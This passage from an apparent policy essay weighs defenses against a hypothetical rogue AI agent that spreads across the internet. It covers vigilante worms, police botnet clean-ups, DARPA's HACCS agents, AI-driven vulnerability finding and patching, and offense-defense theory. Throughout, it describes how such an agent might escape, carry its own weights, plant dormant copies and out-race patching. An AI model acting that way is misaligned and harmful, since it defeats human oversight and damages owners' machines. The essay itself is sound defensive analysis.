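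Wifatch and Hajime kept other intruders out, but this is weak evidence of their authors' motives, because criminals do it too. An intruder gets more out of a machine that no one else is using. In *Are "Good" Computer Viruses Still a Bad Idea?* (1994), Vesselin Bontchev, then a virus researcher at the University of Hamburg, recorded that an early PC virus called Den_Zuko removed a rival called Brain and took its place. Infosec Institute's *Vigilante Malware* likewise notes that Wifatch's way of shutting others out was not new.

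An owner who found a defensive agent evicting a rogue one would see two unknown programs competing for control of the computer and couldn't easily tell which was meant to help. Symantec needed months of observation to form even a tentative view of Wifatch. A rogue AI would also have the same incentive as the criminals to patch the machines it took over, which could lock the defenders out, as Vermeer concedes in his footnote on digital vermin.

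### Can a self-copying program be good?

Researchers were arguing about such programs long before Welchia. Fred Cohen, who did much of the founding work on computer viruses, argued for beneficial viruses in a 1991 paper. USC Viterbi describes his main example, "maintenance viruses" that would take over a system administrator's routine jobs, such as deleting old files, freeing disk space and checking for errors. Cohen complained that people had "not adequately considered the potential for beneficial uses".

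Bontchev's 1994 paper was a reply to this idea. He asked the members of an online forum about viruses why they disliked it, and sorted their answers into twelve objections. Six were technical:

- The author loses control over where the program goes.
- Antivirus software cannot easily tell a good virus from a bad one, and a false alarm costs as much to investigate as a real infection.
- Every copy uses up disk space, memory and processor time.
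- Once copies are everywhere, the author has no good way to fix a bug in all of them.
- The program may not be compatible with machines on which the author never tested it.
- An ordinary program that does not copy itself could do the same job with less risk.

Another four objections were ethical or legal. A good virus changes people's data without permission, and they may lose technical support because of it. Bontchev knew of a lawyer with poor eyesight whose software supplier refused to help until he removed a fairly harmless virus. Criminals could modify the program to carry something destructive, and irresponsible virus writers would use it as an excuse. Bontchev called the last two objections psychological. People stop trusting a machine they no longer control, and the word "virus" itself puts them off.

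Most of the technical objections proved true of Welchia. It spread to a network whose managers did not want it, used up their bandwidth, and did a job they could have done a few days later with an ordinary installation. Wifatch's author conceded the objection about misuse, and BrickerBot's author made misuse easier by publishing the code. All four programs changed other people's machines without permission, but only BrickerBot was designed to ruin them. The objection about technical support seems to have mattered least.

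Two of the objections hold up less well. Bontchev thought it almost impossible to correct a self-spreading program after release, but Wifatch had a network for sending updates to its copies. That network created a new problem, because whoever controlled the updates controlled tens of thousands of devices. The other objection is that an ordinary program could do the same job, though Bontchev himself saw a few exceptions. This applies better to a Navy PC than to a neglected router. The Navy had staff who were about to install the patch, but many of the devices Wifatch reached were never going to get one, which is the best argument the vigilantes had.

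Cohen and Bontchev disagreed less than the titles of their papers suggest. Cohen's maintenance virus would run only on a machine where somebody had placed a particular file as an invitation, and copies that did too little work would shut themselves down. Bontchev accepted that this answered several of his objections, but he complained that nobody checked whether the invitation was genuine or whether the arriving program was the one invited. He also objected that a computer can delete its own old files on a schedule without a virus.

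His own design went further, requiring the owner to send a signed invitation and the program to prove its identity. Without an invitation, the program would do nothing. He did not want it to stop and ask permission on arrival, because it might do so on a hospital computer while a patient depended on it. The most successful example he could find was antivirus updating on a company's network, where employees who declined the update could not log in. WeLiveSecurity's *The Good Virus* (2011) observes that automatic updating was by then pretty much how the antivirus industry worked.

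Schneier (2008), in *Benevolent Worms*, sees the appeal of using a worm to patch other people's computers without asking. Getting people to patch takes negotiation and pleading, and a worm turns this tedious social problem into an enjoyable technical one. He objects to worms for the same reason, because they avoid the need to persuade owners. He writes that it is good to patch other people's machines without annoying them, but not without their consent.

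Consent does not make self-copying safe, however. Bontchev also describes a worm that two Xerox researchers ran in 1982 to make use of idle computers in their own laboratory. They had the right to use those computers, but copies of the worm became corrupted overnight and crashed machines across the network, and the researchers ended the experiments.

### Clean-ups by the police

Police forces have done similar work with the approval of a judge or prosecutor. In a remote clean-up, officers remove malicious software from other people's computers over the network, and the owners usually find out afterwards, if at all.

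| Operation | Who acted, and on what authority | Computers reached | What officials changed | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retadup, 2019 | French gendarmes with the company Avast, approved by prosecutors | About 850,000, mostly in Latin America | Removed the malware | The weaknesses that had let it in |
| Exchange servers, 2021 | FBI, under a US court order | Hundreds in the United States | Deleted one group's access points | The security holes and any other malware |
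| KV Botnet, announced January 2024 | FBI, under a US court order | Hundreds of US routers | Removed the malware and blocked its controllers | Routers exposed again after a restart |
| Moobot, February 2024 | FBI, under a US court order | Well over a thousand routers | Deleted malicious and stolen files and shut the intruders out | Passwords that owners had to change themselves |
| PlugX, announced January 2025 | French police and the FBI, the latter under US warrants | About 4,200 in the United States, more elsewhere | Removed the malware | Copies on storage devices that were not plugged in |
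| Operation Masquerade, April 2026 | FBI, under a US court order | Thousands of US routers | Reset settings and shut the intruders out | Updates and replacements, left to owners |

The Retadup cleanup reached by far the most machines. The botnet's operators used it mainly to mine cryptocurrency, and many of the infected computers regularly contacted a server in France for instructions. The cybercrime unit of the French Gendarmerie took over that server and used it to make the malware delete itself. The computers' owners did not have to do anything, and no serious damage came to light. Because the infected computers already contacted the server, the gendarmes did not need a program that spread. They therefore avoided both the traffic that overwhelmed the Navy's network and the risk of copies reaching places nobody wanted them.

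In all the police operations in the table, officials sent commands to machines that they had already identified as infected or that contacted them, and nothing copied itself. Officials could also choose when to act and test first. SecurityWeek reports that the government tested the KV Botnet operation extensively beforehand on the Cisco and NetGear models involved, to make sure that the routers would keep working and that the operation would not collect their contents. The police clean-ups are therefore decent evidence that officials can remove known malware from known machines without breaking them, but they give much less support to using a program that moves between machines on its own.

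### Removing the intruder but leaving the hole

Officials have been far more cautious about closing security holes than about deleting malware. The clearest case is the Exchange operation of April 2021. Hackers had broken into many organizations' mail servers and left access points for getting back in. Microsoft had released patches, and many owners had installed them or deleted the access points, but hundreds of servers in the United States still had the access points weeks later. The FBI obtained a court order and deleted those left by one group. The Justice Department said the FBI had not patched the servers or looked for other malware. Servers that their owners had not patched could therefore be broken into again.

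There was good reason to stop there, because deleting one file that an intruder left behind is unlikely to interrupt a company's email, whereas updating its mail server might. A more thorough repair also requires officials to know more about a machine they have never seen. But deleting only the file would work less well against a rogue AI agent, which might return through the same security hole within the hour, before the owner could act on the FBI's notice.

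Temporary protection is another compromise. KV Botnet was a network of home and office routers that hackers working for the Chinese state used to conceal their attacks on critical infrastructure. The FBI removed the malware and cut the routers' contact with the machines that controlled them. Owners could undo the protective steps by restarting the router, so anyone who had a problem could easily get the old settings back. But the Justice Department's *U.S. Government Disrupts Botnet* warns that a restarted router becomes vulnerable to reinfection unless the owner takes similar steps. The FBI notified owners directly where it could and asked internet providers to notify the rest. SecurityScorecard, a security company, reported in November 2024 that the botnet's operators were rebuilding it.

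About two weeks after announcing the KV Botnet operation, US officials announced one against Moobot, a botnet made of routers. According to the Justice Department, criminals built it and the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, later took it over for spying. FBI director Christopher Wray said that the bureau had kicked the GRU off well over a thousand routers "and lock[ed] the door behind them", as The Boston Globe (2024) reported. But the GRU got into other routers, and in April 2026 the Justice Department announced an operation against a network of them controlled by Unit 26165, the same GRU unit that had used Moobot.

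In that operation, called Masquerade, the FBI sent commands that reset the routers' settings and stopped the GRU from getting back in, as MeriTalk describes. The GRU had been redirecting traffic from phones and laptops to collect passwords and emails. iTnews' *FBI remotely patched privately-owned routers to evict Russian GRU spies* says the operation covered thousands of devices, whose owners did not know about it beforehand. Changing a router's settings can shut out a particular intruder without updating the router's software. The FBI then advised owners on securing their routers, according to FOX 2 Detroit's *FBI offers urgent guidance on securing home routers* (2026).

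French police, working with the security company Sekoia, led an operation to remove PlugX, a spying tool that US officials linked to hackers working for China. As part of the operation, the FBI cleaned about 4,200 computers in the United States between August 2024 and January 2025. The clean-up had a different limit, since officials could remove PlugX from computers that were online but not from unplugged USB sticks. Gruetzemacher's worry about dormant copies of a rogue AI is a more serious form of this problem, because the AI might have placed the copies deliberately.

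Authorities sometimes cut criminals off from infected devices by seizing the criminals' servers and domains, without entering the devices themselves. In May 2025, US officials seized the domains of Anyproxy and 5socks, two services that sold access to hijacked routers. In March 2026, US and European authorities took down SocksEscort, a similar service that had infected 369,000 devices over about 16 years, according to 3DTested's *DoJ dismantles botnet made of 360,000 infected routers and IOT devices*. Seizures alone do not repair the routers, so another criminal may be able to use them.

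In *Machine Speed is a lie*, a security researcher who writes as MalwareTech recalls activating the "kill switch" in the 2017 WannaCry worm. The switch stopped the worm from encrypting victims' files but not from spreading, and in 2026 he could still see it trying to get into new machines. WannaCry reached between 3 and 16 million computers but encrypted only a couple of hundred thousand. Cutting off a rogue AI's central server might achieve even less, because an agent that carries its own model weights doesn't need instructions from anywhere else.

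### DARPA's attempt to build safer agents

The closest public precedent for defensive agents is Harnessing Autonomy for Countering Cyberadversary Systems (HACCS), a program that DARPA, the US military's research agency, planned in 2017. It funded research into software agents that would enter networks containing botnets, find the malicious software and neutralize it. Defense One (2018) reports an early $1.2 million contract for finding the infected devices.

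The call for proposals, DARPA's *Harnessing Autonomy for Countering Cyber-adversary Systems (HACCS)* (2017), says that most machines in a botnet belong to third parties and that cleaning them up one by one takes too much time and money. The new agents therefore had to work outside DARPA's own networks, even when owners did not know about the infection and took no part in removing it. This was close to what Wifatch's author had built, but DARPA also wanted proof that it was safe.

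DARPA knew about the earlier attempts. *Harnessing Autonomy for Countering Cyberadversary Systems (HACCS)* (Keromytis, 2017), the program manager's slides for would-be contractors, names Welchia, Hajime and another worm called Santy. It describes active defense of this kind as feasible in principle but "unreliable and unsafe".

Several of the safety requirements correspond to Bontchev's objections. An agent had to shut down cleanly once it had finished or found that the network was free of botnets. It could stay on a machine to keep later intruders out, but only for a limited time. Contractors had to minimize side effects and measure any they could not avoid. The agents would also follow "rules of operation", which could place certain networks or devices off limits. Power grids and factories were not excluded in advance, and Keromytis told contractors that the rules would determine whether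 and how an agent could act there.

DARPA set targets for three phases of 16 months each:

| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the internet's addresses surveyed | 5% | 25% | 80% |
| Accuracy in detecting botnets and identifying what is on a network | 80% | 90% | 95% |
| Simulated network layouts on which agents must work | 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Share of agent code verified | 30% | 75% | 95% |
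| Rules of operation | No target | Formally specified | Formally verified |

These targets are demanding, and the requirement to verify the code went far beyond anything the vigilantes had attempted. But 95% accuracy would still leave many errors at the scale of the internet. IPv4, the older internet address format, allows about 4.3 billion addresses. If an agent's makers surveyed 80% of them and got 5% wrong, they would make about 170 million mistakes. Many would be harmless, such as missing an infected camera, but some would send an agent into a clean network or onto a device it had misidentified. The call for proposals asks for agents that would do no harm even when these mistakes occur.

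Verification can prove that an agent follows its rules, but not that the rules are right for a hospital nobody had in mind when writing them. DARPA also left open who would be allowed to use the agents. When a contractor asked about authority for such operations, Keromytis said that doctrine and the legal framework were outside the program's technical scope. The technology would go to "operational partners" who already had the necessary legal powers.

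Very little is public about how well this worked. DARPA's *Exhibit R-2A, RDT&E Project Justification* (2019) contains a budget entry whose description matches HACCS, with about $15 million for 2018, $19 million for 2019 and $22.5 million planned for 2020. At that point, DARPA intended to test the agents in contained and artificial environments. Janes reported in August 2020 that, according to DARPA's Peter Highnam, the program was making progress. DARPA's web page for the program, *Harnessing Autonomy for Countering Cyberadversary Systems*, now lists it as complete and gives no results. DARPA had said from the start that some contractors would need its permission to publish, so the lack of published results is only weak evidence about whether the agents failed or worked well enough for somebody to keep them secret.

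Even complete success in HACCS would carry over only partly to the AI agents of 2026. Its contractors were supposed to prove properties of code that people or their tools had written to a specification. Nobody can yet do the same for a neural network with billions of parameters. A defensive agent built on such a network could have 95% of its code verified and still make every important decision in the unverified network.

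## Can AI fix enough software, with owners' consent, to leave less to take?

DARPA wanted its HACCS agents to enter other people's computers. Most public work on AI repair happens much earlier, in a program's source code. The developer accepts or rejects each fix, and every owner then decides whether to install it. Hardly anyone objects to this in principle, and defenders can start before any rogue agent exists. If they fixed enough vulnerabilities, a rogue agent could break into fewer machines.

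Closing a security hole takes several people. Someone has to find it, someone has to confirm that it is real, and a developer has to write, test and release a patch. Each machine stays vulnerable until its owner installs that patch. AI has helped greatly with finding holes but much less with getting patches installed.

### Finding the holes

CyberGym, an academic test, checks whether a model can find a security flaw in a whole software project without being told where it is. The share of flaws that models could find rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026).

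The final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, in August 2025, also tested repair. The organizers planted 63 holes in real open-source programs (ones whose code anyone can read), and seven teams entered systems that had to work without human help. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems found 54 of the holes and patched 43. They took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch, and each task cost about $152. In the semifinal a year earlier, teams had found 37% of the planted holes and patched 25%.

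The systems did less well on 18 real holes that they came across. CyberScoop reports that they patched 11, all in Java programs, and none of the six in C. *SoK* (2026), a later academic study of the contest, counts 25 real holes and 12 patches. It also finds that a single standard technique could solve around half of the planted holes, and that crashes and other system failures explained most of the gap between the teams' scores. The contest therefore shows that cheap automatic repair is possible, but it is weaker evidence about difficult holes.

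Google has used an agent called Big Sleep to look for security flaws. In one case, Google's threat analysts had seen signs that someone was preparing an attack but could not identify the flaw it would exploit. Big Sleep found the flaw in time, and Google called this the first time an AI agent had directly stopped a flaw from being exploited, according to Techzine. OpenAI launched a security agent called Aardvark in late 2025, according to TechInformed. In June 2026, OpenAI announced Project Daybreak, in which partners look for flaws and patch them.

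In 2026, AI companies also began giving defenders their strongest models before other people could use them. Anthropic started Project Glasswing in April by offering its Claude Mythos Preview model to about 50 organizations that build or maintain important software. A month later, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that they had found more than 10,000 holes of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the web's infrastructure, had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla had found and fixed 271 holes in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in a previous version with an earlier Claude model.

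Anthropic then extended the program to about 150 more organizations (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). In August it began offering customers the results of code scans by a newer model, Mythos 5, without direct access to the model (The Next Web, *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds*, 2026). Google's Fairwind Program similarly gave vetted defenders first access to Gemini 4 Carbon (Kovacs, *Google Touts Powerful Cybersecurity Capabilities in Gemini 4 Carbon Model*, 2026).

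### From a report to a patch

Companies in Glasswing mostly fix their own software in private, so outsiders cannot check how many of the 10,000 holes they have closed. Open-source software is easier to follow. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of the holes that its models have found there, which stood as follows on 2 November 2026:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Candidates that the models produced | 37,966 |
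| Candidates that outside security firms reviewed | 6,376 |
| Candidates that the firms confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Holes that Anthropic or the firms reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Reports that maintainers acknowledged | 3,635 |
| Holes that maintainers patched | 629 |

(Maintainers are the people who look after an open-source program, often as unpaid volunteers. The stages do not nest exactly, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports straight to maintainers without the outside review.)

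About one reported hole in eight therefore has a patch. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, complained in June that maintainers had patched almost none of the holes and that Anthropic would not release the details. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes, with just 15 new ones between early September and early November, while the list of candidates grew by nearly 12,000.

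*Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) compared the two sets of figures. VulnCheck counted the entries that Anthropic's ledger marks as fixed, whereas the figure of 629 includes every patch that a maintainer has released, even if the maintainer never answered the report. The larger number is the better measure of repair. Cornelißen also points out that VulnCheck sells data about security holes, which may explain some of its tone. Some of the shortfall is ordinary delay, since finders conventionally give developers 90 days before publishing a hole, and Anthropic's ledger of holes it had reported or planned to report grew from 2,736 to 7,349 entries in those two months. But even by the larger count, most of the reported holes were still open.

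The number of real holes among the candidates is also uncertain. Reviewers confirmed 94.2% of the candidates they checked, but they checked only a sixth of the total. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) says the 94.2% includes duplicates and holes that maintainers do not intend to fix.

Results have been less impressive for curl, a widely used program for transferring data. In May, its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, spent hours checking five "confirmed" findings from Mythos and found only one real hole, of low severity. According to VulnCheck, curl's developers later rejected 19 of 34 published reports and confirmed six as low severity, with nine still waiting. Experts have gone over curl's code for years, so reports on neglected programs are probably more likely to identify real holes, but those programs also have fewer people to read the reports.

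Each report takes up somebody's time, whether it is right or wrong. Several maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches, and a serious vulnerability took two weeks on average to patch. Since 26 October, the curl project has accepted low- and medium-severity reports only in public, citing an "avalanche" of reports. That saves its developers work, but it also lets attackers read the reports.

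Anthropic now also runs a faster service, which sends reports without human review to projects that sign up. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) says the service is for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious holes. A project with one tired volunteer cannot keep up with those, and its software may be just what a rogue agent would look for.

Smaller efforts have had a much larger share of their findings fixed. FuzzingBrain, a system that came out of the DARPA contest, found 62 holes in 26 projects, and maintainers confirmed 43 and patched 36, according to OpenSSF, an open-source security foundation. Cornelißen's own scanning project reported 120 holes in 15 projects after checking each one, and developers have fixed 80% of them. Both efforts are far smaller than Anthropic's, and Cornelißen is describing his own work, but the results suggest that checking findings carefully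 before reporting them makes a fix much more likely. DARPA paid for this sort of follow-up after its contest, offering finalists up to $10,000 per project. They had found 83 more holes by March 2026, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

Companies also patch software faster when they own the code. In the first three weeks of a tool called Claude Security, customers used it to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities. Anthropic attributes this largely to customers fixing their own software instead of waiting for a volunteer to do it. Many GPU servers belong to companies like these, so faster patching could help deny compute to a rogue agent. But most of those servers also depend to some extent on unpatched open-source code, which could still let the agent in.

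### Can AI write the patches as well?

If maintainers are short of time, sending them a finished patch with each report would help. Google built CodeMender for this purpose. Open-source projects accepted 72 of its fixes in the first six months, according to The Hacker News (2025). Human researchers reviewed every patch before submitting it, according to Google DeepMind (2025).

In July 2026, Google connected CodeMender to OSS-Fuzz, its free service that tests open-source programs by feeding them odd inputs until something crashes. A crash is good evidence that a bug is real, so the service raises very few false alarms. In *From Finding to Fixing*, Kilian and Ingram (2026) write that CodeMender now works out the cause of a crash, writes a patch and tests it. Google engineers still review each patch, though they call this a temporary measure, and Google sends nothing to projects that refuse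 AI-written code. Google also began selling CodeMender to companies that month. In *Google Makes CodeMender Available as Managed AI Security Agent*, Poireault (2026) reports that it confirms a security hole by building an attack and running it in the customer's own sealed test environment.

There is good reason to keep the human reviewers. *SoK* tested how well two general agents, one of them Anthropic's Claude Code, could patch the planted holes from the DARPA contest. Two experts read the patches that passed every automatic test and judged 38% of Claude Code's and 46% of the other agent's to be wrong. Some of the wrong patches stopped the program from crashing without removing the cause, and others changed what the program did. The more accurate contest systems still got 16–21% wrong. Claude Code's use of the model cost about $120 for the whole exercise, while reading its patches took a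 week of expert time.

Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, tested how well two newer models, ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, could patch six serious and complex vulnerabilities in real software. They counted a patch as successful only if it blocked every known way of exploiting the vulnerability and did not wrongly change the program's behavior. Both models rarely succeeded. The researchers think that a highly automated system is currently more likely to cause new problems or hide an old vulnerability than to fix a known one.

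Six holes, chosen partly for their difficulty, are too few to support such a broad conclusion. For routine bugs, the contest and CodeMender's accepted fixes are better evidence, and both are more encouraging. But a bad patch that passes its tests may be worse than no patch, because people stop looking at the hole. That risk is also a good reason for organizations like the Navy to keep testing patches before installing them, and the testing gives attackers more time.

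### A published patch shows attackers where the hole was

Developers are trying to release patches faster. Canonical, which makes the Ubuntu version of Linux, has moved to a two-week cycle of stable updates because AI finds so many bugs, according to Slashdot's *AI Finds So Many Linux Bugs* (2026). Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) describes how the company uses its Gemini models to find, sort and patch security holes in the Chrome browser.

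Chrome is close to the best case, since it has a rich developer and updates itself. Even so, Security Affairs' *Google AI Supercharges Chrome Security, Fixing 1,072 Bugs* quotes Google as saying that a fix typically takes weeks to get from the public code to the version that most people run. During this delay, which Google calls the "patch gap", anyone can compare the old code with the new and work out what the flaw was. Once the update arrives, people put off restarting the browser, so Google is working on updates that need no restart.

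Blaster, the worm that Welchia tried to remove in 2003, appeared less than a month after Microsoft patched the flaw it exploited. AI should make such attacks quicker to prepare. In November 2026, Google announced that an AI framework had turned security patches into working attacks without human help (Riley, 2026, *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*).

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) finds that AI is already measurably changing how fast people discover and exploit security holes. Kovacs (2026), in *Google*, a news report on that study, adds that the holes AI discovers are more likely than others to allow "remote code execution". This means running one's own program on somebody else's machine, which a self-replicating agent needs to do.

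VulnCheck's figures are more reassuring. Of 442 published holes that it credits Anthropic with finding, attackers are known to have used only two. Attackers may not find most of these holes useful, or they may still have plenty of older ones to choose from. The second possibility is a problem for resource denial, because a rogue agent can also use a hole that the developer patched years ago on any machine whose owner never installed the patch. Finding ten thousand more holes does not protect that machine if its owner doesn't install the new patches either.

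Mass patching therefore makes machines safer for owners who install updates within days, but it puts other owners at greater risk than before, because each patch reveals a hole that attackers and rogue agents may not have known about. The overall effect depends on whether owners install patches faster than rogue agents spread, but installation clearly becomes more urgent as discovery gets faster. Anthropic accordingly advises developers to make updates as easy as possible to install and to be more persistent with people who run software with known holes.

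### Should defenders train agents to hack?

Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* that defenders will fall behind attackers if they only repair software. Until recently, they say, a shortage of skilled people protected most computers. A sophisticated attack took months of expert work, so attackers saved it for valuable targets and used crude automated tools on everyone else. An AI agent can try thousands of obscure systems at almost no extra cost, so attacks can be profitable even if nearly all of them fail.

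They do not expect AI companies' safeguards to prevent this. A company can filter a model's training data, teach the model to refuse, or check its answers, but none of these measures stops someone who has the weights of an open model. Defenders should therefore build strong attacking agents of their own to learn which holes an attacker would really use, and in what order, before anyone uses them. Such agents can learn quickly in "cyber ranges", artificial networks built for practice, because an attack there either works or fails.

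Zhuo and colleagues would keep the attacking agents inside isolated ranges that record everything they do, and release more capable versions only in stages. They would use the agents' discoveries to patch software and to train separate defensive agents that can find and repair holes but not attack. Only the defensive agents would leave the ranges, so the plan doesn't involve hacking back.

An obvious objection is that the same skill serves an attacker. A thief who copied such an agent's weights would get everything it had learned in training, and an agent that escaped would be far better prepared than an ordinary model to take over computers. Zhuo and colleagues admit that keeping the skill in responsible hands would be very hard, and suggest strict control over who can use it. They spend more time on two other objections, that attackers may be slow to adopt AI and that AI progress may stall.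 They answer that attackers have often adopted cheap but unreliable tools, and that planning around a slowdown would be risky.

Much of this debate has become outdated since February. The best CyberGym score in Zhuo and colleagues' paper was 28.9%, and models now exceed 85%, so companies' main models already have much of the skill the paper proposed that defenders develop. This supports the paper's view that attacking ability was coming anyway. It also weakens the case for extra training, since defenders with early access can already use very capable models, and CodeMender shows that a repair tool may need to attack a program to confirm a hole. The weakest part of the plan is the isolated range. Several of the 2026 break-ins at real organizations happened during tests that went wrong, and the same mistake would be more dangerous with a range full of agents trained specifically to attack.

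### Machines that consent cannot reach

Owners who leave automatic updates on have agreed to fixes in advance, so a developer can patch millions of machines within weeks without asking each time. Many browsers, phones and laptops update this way. Patching with consent also reaches most GPU servers, the machines that a rogue agent would most want.

Fixing software with owners' consent works badly on old household devices. Manufacturers stop issuing updates for a router or camera after some years, but people keep using it because it still works. The Justice Department said that the vast majority of the routers in the KV Botnet were vulnerable because they had reached this "end of life" stage. Even owners who consented to a fix would have had no update to install and would have needed new routers. Other machines have patches available, but the owner has forgotten the machine, does not know that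 it runs the vulnerable software, or has decided that an update is not worth the risk of breaking something.

Zhuo and colleagues expect AI agents to make these neglected systems worth attacking. A defender can often tell from outside that such a machine is vulnerable, but may have no way to find out who owns it. If a rogue agent were spreading through these machines, waiting for the owners' permission would mean leaving the machines to the agent, and people would press governments or security companies to access them without permission.

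A defender who broke into an unsupported router, though, would still have no manufacturer's patch to install. The defender could change the router's settings, as the FBI has done, or disable it, as BrickerBot's author did. An AI might write a new patch, but the manufacturer would not test it.

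## Does the balance between attack and defense reward acting first?

Many people in security believe that breaking into a computer is much easier than defending one. If they are right, waiting for owners to install patches might work less well than seizing neglected routers and servers before a rogue agent does, or attacking the agent at the first sign of it. Political scientists have studied a similar temptation for states to strike first since the 1970s, and engineers have calculated how races between worms and patches turn out. Their work gives good reasons to act early, but mostly by patching, which does not require breaking into computers.

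### Why easy attack tempts people to strike first

Offense-defense theory is about how the difficulty of attacking, compared with that of defending, affects the chance of war. In its classic statement, *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis observes that many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. Britain, for example, needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same navy could raid any coast and cut off any colony. Because of this problem, which Jervis calls the security dilemma, two states that are both content with things as they are may still arm against each other.

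The dilemma is worst when attack has the advantage. A state that a surprise attack could destroy has reason to keep a large army, distrust everyone, and attack at the slightest provocation if conditions are favorable. Its rival knows this and has the same reason to go first, so a false alarm can start a war that neither side wanted. A state that can survive a surprise attack can wait, rather than having to act at what Jervis calls the "first, and ambiguous, sign of menace".

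Signs of a rogue agent will often be ambiguous. If defenders believed they could lose the internet by waiting an hour, they would have to treat every unfamiliar model on a server as an attack. Backups and spare capacity would give them time to check.

The dilemma also eases when others can tell defensive measures from offensive ones. Jervis notes that people can put bars on their windows without alarming anyone except criminals. A patch on one's own server is like those bars. A program that breaks into foreign computers to look for a rogue agent may provoke retaliation, because a government that finds it cannot know what else it is for.

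Jervis's theory fits the rogue agent less well. He was writing about states that might be satisfied if they felt safe, and nobody knows whether a rogue agent would respond to reassurance. The security dilemma would arise mainly among the governments chasing the agent.

Later work has questioned whether easier attack always makes states worse off. In *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, Bressler, Trager and Dafoe (2024) model two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. In their model, the states' welfare first falls and then rises as attack gets easier. The states still do best when defense has a strong advantage, because attacking is difficult and keeping the peace takes few arms.

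### Which attacks are easier than defense?

In land warfare, a common rule of thumb is that an invader needs three times as many soldiers as the defender. Rebecca Slayton of Cornell University argues that the opposite belief about computers, that attackers have the advantage, is too general to be useful. Her 2017 Belfer Center policy brief, *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, compares the attacker's benefits minus costs with the defender's. The result depends on the attacker's goal and how well each side manages complicated technology. Many break-ins succeed because the attacker's goal is simple and the defender's systems are badly run.

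Her main example is Stuxnet, the worm that the United States and Israel used to sabotage Iran's nuclear centrifuges. It probably cost the attackers more than it cost Iran, and it set the nuclear program back by less than three months. The attackers had to learn how the centrifuges worked, which took expensive and risky spying. However, in *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?*, the full article behind the brief, Slayton adds that any measure of the balance must include how much each side values the target. In the Stuxnet case, both sides valued Iran's program at far more than they spent. According to a contributor to an ISSF scholars' roundtable, her view is that some kinds of offenses have an advantage against some kinds of defenses.

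By this reasoning, a rogue agent has the advantage when it takes a neglected server, because it only has to get a program running and the owner is not paying attention. Keeping control of a well-run GPU cluster for months would be much harder. A hunter/killer AI would also have a difficult job, because it would have to find one program on an unfamiliar machine, remove all of it and leave everything else working. The hunter might therefore find it hard to attack the same servers that the rogue agent takes easily.

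Slayton also warns that governments preparing to attack may keep security holes secret instead of helping people fix them. The makers of a hunter would have the same motive, since a hunter that breaks in needs unpatched holes. Each hole they kept secret would also be open to the rogue agent.

In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argue that growing investment on both sides may first help attackers and later help defenders. To see how, suppose a program has 100 security holes, and attacker and defender each have the same independent chance of finding any one of them. If that chance is 10%, the attacker can expect to find 9 holes that the defender has missed. As better tools raise the chance for both sides, the expected number rises to 25 at 50%, then falls to 9 at 90% and about 1 at 99%. Defenders gain from this only if they close the holes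 they find.

The calculation assumes that the two sides search independently, which may not be true of AI models. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, imagines a strong defensive agent that closes a million holes and a weak attacking agent that finds only a thousand. If both search at random, the attacker needs just one hole that the defender missed. But if the stronger agent finds everything the weaker one would find, the attacker has no holes left to use. Models trained on similar data may well find similar holes, which is a strong argument for defenders to search first with a better model and patch what they find.

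### A defender who breaks in becomes the attacker

Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University, collected nine arguments that attackers have the advantage in cyber conflict and nine that defenders do, and considered how AI might change each. He lists 44 possible effects and concludes that there is no single answer.

Several of the defender's advantages come from controlling the network. Defenders decide how it is laid out, what software it runs and which connections it allows. They can watch everything on it, keep backups and unplug a machine. They can also run large AI models on their own hardware, whereas an intruder has to use the victim's computer or send data back and forth, and either may reveal the intruder. Lohn gives the example of searching a gigabyte of software for security flaws, which is easy for a defender but which an intruder can't do on the spot without risking detection.

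A hunter on a stranger's computer would lose most of these advantages. It would not know the machine, might have little memory to work with and could set off the owner's alarms. A rogue agent that had been there for a month could have rearranged the machine to suit itself. Defenders could give a hunter whole data centers, as Vermeer points out, but these would help more with work done from a distance, such as studying the rogue agent's code, than with work the hunter must do on a television box.

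A hunter would also lack some of an attacker's usual advantages. Lohn notes that attackers can choose their targets and tolerate many failures, whereas defenders have to keep systems running. A hunter would have to go where the rogue agent was, and a failed attempt might crash someone's server or reveal how the hunter worked.

Intrusion also creates pressure to act quickly. A way into a computer stops working once someone patches the hole, so whoever has it may want to use it before then, a pressure Lohn calls "use it or lose it". It would affect a government with a hunter as well as a rogue agent. Lohn adds that AI might ease the pressure by making new holes easier to find, since an attacker who can replace a lost hole doesn't need to rush.

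Lohn suggests that the advantage might shift between attackers and defenders as AI improves. Once AI defenders are reliable enough to work alone, they might secure so many systems that equally reliable attackers struggle. Expert AI attackers might then regain the advantage, until superhuman defenders build systems that even superhuman attackers find hard to break. Judging by their CyberGym scores, current models are probably near the expert stage at finding flaws, which is the worst of the three stages for defenders.

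### What early patching is worth

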